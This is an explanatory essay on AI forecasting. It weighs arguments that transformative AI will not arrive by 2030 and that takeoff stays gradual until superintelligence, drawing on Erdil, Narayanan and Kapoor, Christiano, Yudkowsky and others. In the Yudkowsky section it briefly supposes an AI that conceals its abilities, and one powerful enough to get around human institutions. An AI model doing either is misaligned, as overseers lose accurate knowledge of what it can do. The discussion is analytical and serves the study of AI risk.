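# Arguments against transformative AI within four years and against rapid takeoff before superintelligence

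## The two claims and what would count as transformation

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting is the attempt to estimate when AI systems will reach given levels of ability and how this will affect the economy and society. Most disputes in the field are about either timelines (the number of years until some milestone) or the speed of takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it). Policymakers now follow both timelines and takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) within one to four years.

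People make two claims against the expectation of a sudden transformation in the near future. The first is that AI cannot transform the world within four years, because chip factories, power supply and data centres take longer than that to build, and employers take longer than that to make full use of new tools. The second is that AI can speed up technological progress only gradually until it reaches superintelligence, meaning that it is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People often make both claims together, and each gives the other some support. For example, if AI cannot speed up the construction of a chip factory, the factory will take as long to build as it always has. But either claim could be false while the other is true.

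The four-year claim is also stronger than it may look. Its proponents effectively rule out transformation, which means a probability close to zero. Someone who gives transformation a one-in-ten chance by the end of 2030 thinks it will probably not happen but still rejects the claim.

### Holding one claim without the other

| | AI short of superintelligence speeds up technology only gradually | AI short of superintelligence could speed up technology abruptly |
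|---|---|---|
| **No transformation by the end of 2030** | Decades of steady construction and adoption | Nothing dramatic this decade, then a leap within a year or two once AI can do research |
| **Transformation by the end of 2030 is possible** | Steady gains that add up sooner than sceptics expect, or little visible change until superintelligence arrives and does the transforming | AI takes over AI research in the next few years, and technology speeds up sharply soon after |

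People have defended or at least entertained all four combinations. Daniel Kokotajlo half-suspects that a late arrival would bring an extremely fast takeoff, because so much compute (chips and the computing work done on them) would have accumulated by then. He raises the possibility in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from his research group, the AI Futures Project. Someone who shares this suspicion can be alarmed about a takeoff in 2045 without worrying about one in 2030.

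Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest quadrant of a "two-by-two matrix" of timelines and takeoff speeds. Ajeya Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, describes a classic fast-takeoff view in which AI improves its own software to godlike levels within months while physical technology hardly changes, and only then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. Someone with that view can also reject the four-year claim while accepting that systems short of superintelligence change technology slowly.

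Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are among those who reject both claims. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect AI to make human AI researchers dispensable in 2027. Paul Christiano, long known for arguing that takeoff would be continuous, has moved toward their view. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two.

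Forecasters disagree about whether early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together. Altman thought that short timelines would make a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be fewer spare chips when a method that could exploit them was found. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early automation of coding was correlated with faster takeoff, partly because some of the same assumptions drive both. Kokotajlo doubted that this correlation was right.

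### The ladder of milestones

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters often quantify this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses the same figure. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three years.

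Some forecasters use a softer definition, under which AI counts as transformative if it would produce such growth when used everywhere it was profitable. This definition ignores the delay between having a technology and using it, which is much of what the four-year claim is about. The claim concerns changes in the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, so no test score would refute it, however high.

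A series of AI capability milestones lies below that threshold. The plain definitions given here for the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) follow *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and Lifland and colleagues. The exact tests come from the AI Futures Project, which imagines dropping each system into the present day.

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Exact test |
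|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | With 5% of the company's compute, the AI does the coding as productively as human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI | The AI passes the coder test and, with 1% of the compute, has research judgement equal to that of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best |
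| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can automate white-collar work | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI can automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI stands twice as far above the best human as the best human stands above the median professional |
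| Effects in the physical world | Factories, medicines, machines and economic growth change visibly | No agreed test |

The SAR differs from the automated coder in research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and interpreting the results. Automated coders let a company carry out its ideas faster, but it still needs people to supply good ideas until it has a SAR.

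The project spells out a rule for superintelligent researchers that is similar to the test for superintelligence but more precise. It measures ability in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread within a population. If the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median researcher, a superintelligent one must be six above the best, or nine above the median.

TED-AI ranks below superintelligence on this ladder, so the claim about gradual progress covers chatbots, coding assistants and even a system that could do nearly every office job in the United States. Anyone who defends the claim has to explain why even that last system would change technology only gradually.

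The last row need not come last in time. Weaker systems can change parts of the physical world before anyone builds a TED-AI, and a superintelligence could exist for a while inside one company with little effect outside it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and measurable change in society. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the third. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

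Many disagreements about dates arise because each side has a different milestone in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists some of the end points people mean when they talk about timelines, including the first system with a particular capability, some impact in the physical world, and the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. *Updating my AI timelines* dates transformative AI to when world output grows by more than 30% a year. It adds that AI could be general, highly competent and dangerous well before then, so a forecast for AGI might be much earlier.

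A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much wording alone can change an answer. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the economic deployment that full automation requires. That explanation is doubtful because, according to the AI Futures Project, the question was when all occupations would become fully automatable, and machines that outperform people at every task would seem to meet that condition. Some of the gap probably reflects unsettled opinions rather than a considered view about adoption.

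### Three yardsticks for takeoff speed

The oldest measure of takeoff is the time between two capability milestones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called the transition slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Recent forecasters use narrower bands. The AI Futures Project forecasts the time from automated coder to superintelligence, and counts less than a year as fast.

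Davidson measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that employers would profit from automating the task and could do so within a year if they prioritized it.

A second measure is the growth of world output. Christiano proposed in 2018 that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in modern experience, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval. In work for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one ratio to historical estimates of output, checking whether it had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as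 many. He found apparent cases only between 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC, around and after the beginnings of agriculture, a period with sparse records.

Cotra prefers to look at physical technology. She takes the average pace of progress over the past 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year will bring once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view, each calendar year soon brings centuries of progress. On what she calls the slow view, change takes longer because AI must also automate the physical side of its own production, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks of AI expect a modest speed-up or none. Of the three yardsticks, hers best fits the claim about gradual progress, since that claim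 is about technology.

"Gradual" can be misleading, because progress without any sudden jump can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is gradual and continuous but still very steep.

The yardsticks can also give different results for the same events. Suppose human workers produce a constant $100 trillion a year and AI output adds to theirs. AI output starts at $1 billion in year 0, the year of the first automated coder, and quadruples every year. Superintelligence arrives in year 9.

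| Year | AI output ($ trillion) | World output ($ trillion) | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 101.0 | 1% |
| 6 | 4.1 | 104.1 | 3% |
| 7 | 16.4 | 116.4 | 12% |
| 8 | 65.5 | 165.5 | 42% |
| 9 | 262.1 | 362.1 | 119% |

Nine years between the milestones is slow compared with the one or three years that forecasters argue about. The takeoff is still fast by Christiano's test, because world output more than doubles between year 8 and year 9 after growing by only 65% over the previous four years. AI output grows at a constant rate throughout, but for most of the period it is too small a part of world output to noticeably affect it. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this argument in general terms.

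The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI output doubled every year instead of quadrupling, world output in this example could never double within a single year, and the takeoff would be slow by both measures. In a reply to the essay, Christiano put the dividing line at roughly a tripling each year.

Takeoff could also be rapid without transforming the economy at first. AI might go from automated coder to superintelligence in six months of 2028 while regulation and a shortage of machinery held world growth at 10% a year, which doubles output in about seven years. Davidson's model includes such a bottleneck. With physical capital and technology held fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour from AI raises world output only about fourfold. He also warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. Low growth in 2029 would therefore be good evidence that AI had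 not yet transformed the economy, but it would not be a reliable guide to AI's capabilities.

### A window that moves

The claim that transformative AI will not arrive within four years, if made in December 2026, covers the period to December 2030. The same claim made in December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, covered a period that is now ending. Measured by world output, it was correct, because growth has stayed far below 30% a year.

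That success does not carry over to the new window, because each window is the same length but starts with more capable AI. If transformation came at the end of 2040, a forecast of no transformation within four years would be true every December through 2035 and false from December 2036 on. A forecaster who had been right many times in a row would have learned little about when the forecast would fail.

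The end date also matters for construction. A chip factory or power station has a lead time, the delay between the decision to build and first use. At ordinary building speeds, a project with a lead time of more than four years cannot be in use before the end of 2030 unless a company has already decided to build it.

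## The case that four years is too short

The broader argument against transformative AI by the end of 2030 is that several slow steps must come first, and that most of them cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Researchers must develop the abilities that AI still lacks. Companies must build enough chips, data centres and power supply to run the new systems on a large scale. Developers must make the systems reliable, and regulators, insurers and customers must accept them. Employers must then reorganise work around the systems.

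The argument holds even if none of these steps is impossible or unusually slow. On the "slow diffusion" view that Sarma and colleagues describe, approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure delay adoption however capable the AI is. Electricity took decades to measurably raise productivity. Some institutions hardly change at all. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

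### A worked example

Suppose the missing abilities take two more years, the hardware three years, testing and approval a year and a half, and reorganisation three years. These durations are invented, but none is extreme. Times in the table are in years from December 2026.

| Step | Strictly in sequence | Steps overlap | Steps overlap and AI shortens some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers develop the missing abilities | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
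| Companies build the hardware | 2 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Developers make the systems reliable and get them approved | 5 to 6.5 | 2 to 3.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Employers reorganise | 6.5 to 9.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Transformation | mid-2036 | mid-2032 | end of 2029 |

The steps take nine and a half years if done one after another. Even if the missing abilities arrived tomorrow, the transformation would not come until mid-2034, which is why many proponents of this argument are not swayed by impressive new models.

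The second scenario keeps every duration the same but starts some steps earlier. Companies order hardware before the abilities exist, as they are already doing, and employers begin to reorganise a year before testing and approval are complete. This brings the date forward by four years to mid-2032, which is still too late.

In the last scenario, AI also does some of the work, halving the time needed for the missing abilities and for reorganisation, and cutting testing and approval from 18 months to 12. The transformation then happens within the window. Speeding up those three steps further would not bring the date forward, because the hardware takes three years. If the hardware took five years, the transformation would be delayed until the end of 2031.

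The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates the same effect with a two-step research process of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI automates only the summarising, people must still do the pipetting before anyone can write the next paper.

### Historical delays, and whether they prove too much

Matthew Barnett made an early version of the case in an essay from the days of GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. He pointed out that most technologies take decades to go from first development to wide impact. He also thought that people overestimated how general AI was. Many AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s had expected that a machine that mastered chess would soon master other tasks. Barnett himself saw no way to make a successor to GPT-3 manage a corporation. Finally, he expected regulation to slow AI as it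 had slowed nuclear power. He thought these effects together would add decades to existing forecasts, and he found it hard to see how transformative AI could arrive within 50 years.

One reader objected that such arguments apply to almost any technology, including self-driving cars, 3D printing and smartphones, yet nobody would predict that all of them would take 50 years. The reader added that someone could have made the same case about AI 40 years earlier, and that a 50-year forecast made then would have had only ten years left. Barnett answered that he had meant to point out considerations that other forecasters had neglected, not to weigh all the evidence.

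This is a good objection to the figure of 50 years. Deployment lag and regulation do push the date back, but Barnett's examples do not establish how far. Another reader accepted both points and added only about five years to his own forecast. However, the argument that four years is too short requires a much shorter delay than Barnett's argument did. If the delay begins only once the technology is ready, even five years would push the transformation past the end of 2030.

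Other readers doubted that the history of earlier technologies applies. They argued that most inventions need people who know how to use them, whereas an AI that could do every part of a human job would be more like a highly skilled immigrant, who finds work within weeks. Barnett replied that people have vast informal experience of how reliable other people are, but almost none with AI. He therefore expected large companies to wait for a long track record before letting an AI act as chief executive, even if it seemed to do the job well.

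Barnett has since shortened his timeline considerably. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he put his median for transformative AI at 2047 and the most likely date at around 2035. He had underestimated how good language models would be at long chains of reasoning and how much companies could gain by spending more on training, and he had given more thought to AI speeding up its own development. A model he built gave a median of 2037. He still thought that others underestimated the delay from regulation, but he now expected it to be 3 to 10 years instead of 20. He later wrote that he would completely rewrite what he had said about generality.

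By March 2025 Barnett was arguing the other side. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025), a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, he and his colleague Ege Erdil debated when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's median estimate was 10 to 15 years and Erdil's was 30 to 35 years or more. Growth of 5% is far below the 30% threshold for transformation, so even Barnett's new position did not amount to a forecast of transformation by 2030.

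### Missing abilities

A month later, Erdil (2025) set out his own argument in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, meaning all work people can do from home on a computer. His reasons concern the first two steps in the chain, which are the abilities AI lacks and the computing power it would need.

Much of his case depends on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. People do arithmetic badly because they didn't evolve to do it, so computers overtook them early. Perception, movement and everyday judgement had far longer to evolve. In the podcast, Erdil said progress had been slow in agency (pursuing a goal through many steps), common sense and routine physical tasks. He pointed out that models with advanced knowledge still failed at simple tasks that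 depended on context, and he thought the evolutionary history of these abilities suggested that some of them are very complex.

Erdil therefore expects AI at first to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the sort of online research OpenAI's Deep Research tool does. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on longer tasks and tasks that mix text with images and sound. Models also need more examples than people do to learn something.

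As a rough guide, he asks when the computing capacity of the world's AI chips will match that of all human brains. He estimates that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which gives about 10^25 for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21, roughly 1/2,500 as many. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, then in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the capacity of all human brains.

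This standard is probably too strict for the milestone, because only a minority of people do remote work. AI also has advantages over human workers. For example, a company can train a model once and then run many copies. Erdil accepts that these advantages will matter in the long run, but he found no sign of them in the revenue figures. The AI industry was earning about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, close to world output per person, and that figure had not risen since the release of ChatGPT.

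The argument about agency has held up worst of any in this case. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised Google for omitting much of the information outsiders would need to judge the result. They still counted it as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. Erdil's expectation about cost has also proved wrong for this kind of work, because no human team would write an operating system for so little money.

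The rest of Erdil's list has held up better. Google's prompt was many thousands of lines long, so people may still have done much of the work of deciding what to build, and programming an operating system does not test physical skill or learning from a few examples. AI has not come close to taking over remote work as a whole either. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument Kapoor and Narayanan summarise, observed in May 2026 that unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. These figures could mean that AI still lacks the abilities, or that employers have not used them yet.

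### Which trend to extrapolate

Erdil's other main argument is that no trend, if extended, puts transformative AI only a few years away. No benchmark measures the ability to do remote work in general, and nobody knows how impressive a model must be before it can. Labour's share of the American economy can be measured, but extending that trend would give a date a century or more away. People who expect transformative AI within a few years usually reason that AI has improved enormously in five years and does not seem to have far to go.

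Erdil prefers NVIDIA's revenue, because the company publishes it every quarter and sells to most of the industry. His calculation goes as follows:

- Labour receives about 60% of American output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. Remote work therefore earns about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States.
- The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so four times this figure gives roughly $30 trillion for the world. Erdil lowers it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.
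- If NVIDIA's revenue keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, which means 2032 or 2033.

Erdil thinks that NVIDIA's revenue growth will slow well before revenue reaches $20 trillion a year. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. NVIDIA's revenue had been growing linearly since early 2023, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to the annual rate. At that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil considers much too pessimistic. His preferred forecast lies between linear growth and constant annual doubling, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings then take about 26 years instead of seven.

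The weak point is the $20 trillion threshold, which is based on customers paying as much for AI as they now pay for the workers. Cheap AI could do all the same work for far less. If the true threshold were $2 trillion, the trend without any slowdown would reach it more than three years sooner, in 2029 or 2030. Erdil would still expect a slowdown, but whether his fastest extrapolation falls inside the four-year window depends on how much customers would pay for AI, which nobody knows.

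A self-reinforcing acceleration in AI research could also break the trend. Erdil doubts that this will happen through software alone, because researchers need real-world data and chips for experiments as well as ideas, and because he thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general. But he calls these arguments "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within ten years, progress in algorithms becomes ten times faster for at least several months without much growth in the stock of chips.

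### When each advance must wait for the last

Narayanan and Kapoor place the delay at a later stage. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to bring great changes, but slowly. In slides about the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

The essay divides progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Steve Newman explains in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, that later stages also affect earlier ones, because developers learn from real use what the next invention has to fix. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself.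 Self-driving cars have taken about two decades, because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads before they could collect the data for the next one.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most valuable work is more like driving than like chess. Companies keep much of their knowledge secret, and much of the rest has never been written down. Laboratory tests can also mislead. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Learning about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and society will not let AI developers run as many of those as they want.

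If this is right, most of the overlaps in the worked example can't happen. Suppose the transformation requires three more generations of AI, and each needs two years of development, deployment and feedback before the next can begin. The transformation would then take six years, even with unlimited chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast does not depend on AI capabilities stalling. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they told readers not to treat it as evidence for their view, or to treat a breakthrough the next day as evidence against it. The progress of 2026 therefore does not refute their forecast. It would weaken their forecast if AI became good at messy practical work without first learning from years of use.

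Newman lists ways this might happen. AI can practise programming in the laboratory, and a system that became superhuman at it might acquire general skills that carry over to other work. AI might also adapt itself to existing jobs, which would spare employers much of the reorganisation. He concludes that the essay rests mainly on the prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to behave unlike past technologies, and on people choosing to keep humans in charge of AI systems and not cut corners on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. Part of the delay they expect is therefore one they recommend, and companies or governments could shorten it by ignoring their advice.

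Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents are the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI, in institutions, regulation and access to data, so better design would not remove them. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does improve itself in this way.

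### Unlikely or ruled out

Erdil's figures do not rule out transformation within four years, although he is often cited for the view that it is far away. He gives a 30% chance that AI will do all remote work within ten years, and his median is 20 years. Together these fit a steady chance of about 3.5% a year, or 13% over any four years. Given what he says about trends, he would presumably put the chance lower for the next four years, and transformation would come later than the automation of remote work, so his chance of transformation by then might be a few per cent. His figures date from April 2025, before much of the recent progress in agents.

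Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to ruling out transformative AI within four years, though they do not give a probability. When asked in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the AI 2027 team published in Asterisk, they expected gradual growth like that brought by earlier technologies. They still hold that view, but with a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". In the same talk, he explains why he is not losing sleep over self-improving AI. He evidently thinks a discontinuity is unlikely, but his framework does not rule one out by 2030.

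Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an outcome look less likely than it is, because it treats the steps as independent and assumes that there is no way around any of them. For example, if ten steps each have an 80% chance of success, this method gives only about an 11% chance that all ten succeed. But if AI masters research by 2028, it can probably also help to test products and reorganise companies, so success at one step makes success at the others more likely.

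Adding up durations has a similar weakness, because the total depends on how much the steps overlap and how much AI shortens them. A single step could rule out transformation only if no amount of money or intelligence could get it finished by the end of 2030. The most obvious candidate is building chip factories and power supplies.

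## The case that systems short of superintelligence speed things up gradually

The second claim, that AI will speed up technology only gradually until superintelligence arrives, can hold even if every chip factory opens on schedule. It rests on three arguments: developers usually build a weaker system before a strong one, people do whatever work the current systems cannot do, and the rest of the work is held back by the parts that AI speeds up least.

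### Weaker systems come first

The first argument, which Christiano made in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and so normally comes earlier, and that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would have almost as much impact. If some future AI makes research ten times faster, an earlier one will probably have made it eight times faster, and one before that five times. The pace of research would then rise in steps instead of jumping straight from normal to ten times faster.

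Christiano's evidence is mostly historical. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he points to chess programs, computers and ships, which all improved along fairly smooth curves. Even the industrial revolution is hard to spot on a long-run graph of British output. Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception he acknowledges. AlphaGo also looks like an exception, because it suddenly played Go far better than earlier programs, but Christiano attributes that jump to a lack of earlier interest in the problem. In a field with a lot of money and many competitors, he expects somebody to find and sell each intermediate improvement.

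Christiano thought that AI might first raise economic growth to around 50% a year, and that growth of 100% a year would probably follow within years rather than months or decades. He also pointed out that a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner, because systems well short of superintelligence are already changing the world.

For any given date of superintelligence, gradual progress makes early transformation more likely, which is a difficulty for anyone who makes both sceptical claims. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2032. If takeoff is abrupt, the world in 2030 may look much like today's. If it is gradual, systems only two years short of superintelligence will be in use by the end of 2030, and their effects may already be transformative.

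Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since 2008 that takeoff would be extremely fast, objected to this framing in his comments on the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He pointed out that the date of superintelligence isn't fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, so they expect large effects later, counting from today. This is a fair correction, and it shows how someone can consistently hold both sceptical claims. But they must also forecast that superintelligence will still be a long way off in 2030, and the continuity argument doesn't support that forecast.

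### A smooth curve with an abrupt effect

Yudkowsky's main reply is that progress can look smooth on a graph drawn afterwards and still arrive abruptly for the people living through it. A pile that almost sustained a nuclear reaction did come before the first self-sustaining reactor in Chicago, but only an hour before. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate transforms society.

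Real benchmarks have a similar problem. Perplexity, an old metric for language models, measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. The early GPT models roughly continued the existing trend in perplexity, but nobody could have worked out from that trend what score a model would need to be useful rather than a toy. So a forecaster can predict a model's score years ahead and still be surprised by what the model can do.

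Yudkowsky also rejects Christiano's second premise, that a slightly worse system has nearly the same impact. He notes that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas came out a year before it and handled 10% as many transactions. His favourite example is human evolution: chimpanzees share most of the human brain design, but they have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. If AI history since 1955 ran at the same relative pace as animal evolution since the Cambrian period, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans would correspond to about one year of AI history.

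Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so large and easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and would not leave such improvements unused. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department, so its sales would jump as soon as someone noticed. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution still shows that a small change to a brain can unlock many abilities at once.

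Christiano's argument is the stronger one here. Human evolution is a single case, and the difference he identifies is real. But the case does show that a continuity argument depends on its premise about competition. A company that found a major improvement and kept it secret for a year could produce a jump that surprised outsiders.

Yudkowsky also objects that slow adoption, which sceptics cite as evidence against transformative AI within four years, would hide the intermediate steps that are supposed to make progress gradual. He expects regulation and caution to keep partly capable AI out of most of the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he observed in 2021, so an AI that designed one in an hour would not get it to patients noticeably sooner. World output would therefore stay on trend until some AI became powerful enough to get around human institutions. An AI that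 concealed its abilities would also hide the intermediate steps.

Christiano found this objection too vague to test. He offered to forecast AI revenue, the number of jobs AI does, or any other measure of impact Yudkowsky chose. The two had trouble agreeing on a test because they expected much the same things until shortly before superintelligence. When they discussed whether investment in AI would reach hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical because he thought regulation would make profitable uses hard to deploy. Investment has since reached that scale, which counts in Christiano's favour but does not show whether progress will be equally smooth just before superintelligence.

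The debate seems to have won some people over to Yudkowsky, though most forecasters still sided with Christiano. According to Astral Codex Ten, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a slow takeoff, by Christiano's test, a 69% chance, down by about 4% after the debate. Christiano, the best-known defender of continuity, himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, so he was far from ruling out that systems short of superintelligence could speed things up suddenly.

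### People fill the gaps

In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a transcript of a related conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a different reason to expect gradual change: at any point, people will be doing whatever AI cannot. Suppose a branch of science involves 100 tasks. AI does five of them at first, then 15, then 40, then 80, and people do the rest. Work speeds up at each stage, but AI doesn't take over from people on any single day.

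The operating system that Google's AI agents wrote from a very long prompt fits this description. Ngo thinks culture caused such a sharp break in human history because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn from. If they'd had one, they would have developed more gradually.

Yudkowsky also expected businesses to be made up mostly of people, with AI doing the one thing it did well. But he thought this was a reason AI would have little economic effect until it could do without people entirely. As long as people had to do most of the tasks, AI could add only marginally to what they already did. The two men disagreed about what would happen when this arrangement ended.

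Ngo also argued that AI would probably not jump straight from useless to brilliant at research. People of low ability and people like Einstein have very similar brains, so it would be a strange coincidence if the limits of AI trained by current methods fell exactly in the narrow gap between them. He therefore expected AI to pass weaker human researchers well before it matched the best. Yudkowsky thought such AI would get stuck below even the weakest humans at science, and that going further would require something new. He admitted that the range from weak to strong human performance was wider than he had once thought, because the AlphaGo programs took a couple of years to go from professional level to beating the world's best.

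The gap-filling argument is convincing while people still do much of the work. It is weaker near the end of that period, because people work more slowly than AI. If AI does 99 of a project's 100 tasks almost instantly, the one left to people takes nearly all the time, and handing it to AI speeds up the whole project.

### What the slowest task allows

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, makes this precise. He used the idea in 1967 to show why adding processors to a computer brings limited gains when some of a program's steps must run one after another. If a share s of the work runs k times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, then

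overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That work now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the other 20 days of work would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 5 times.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is infinitely fast |
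|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The top rows support gradualism. While people still do half the work, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace, so large gains on individual tasks produce modest gains overall. The bottom rows support it less, because automating another 4% of the original work, from 95% to 99%, multiplies the maximum speedup by five.

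How abrupt the rise is therefore depends on how AI takes over the last human tasks. In the next table, AI does its share of the work 100 times faster than people do. In one case it takes over another tenth of the original work each year, and in the other the human share halves each year.

| Year | Human share, falling by a tenth of the original work | Overall speed-up | Human share, halving | Overall speed-up |
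|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 25% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 30% | 3.3 | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 4.8 | 6.3% | 13.9 |
| 4 | 10% | 9.2 | 3.1% | 24.4 |
| 5 | 0% | 100 | 1.6% | 39.3 |

When the human share keeps halving, the pace rises quickly but fairly evenly. When AI takes over the work at a steady rate, the pace less than doubles in each of the first four years and then rises elevenfold in the fifth, even though the AI's progress from task to task hasn't changed. An observer in year 4 would have a long record of gradual acceleration, with no sign in it of the coming jump.

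A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could take over the last human tasks in AI research without being superintelligent. Amdahl's law therefore doesn't support the claim that progress must stay gradual until superintelligence, unless something other than human labour still limits the pace. In AI research, the most likely limit is the compute needed for experiments.

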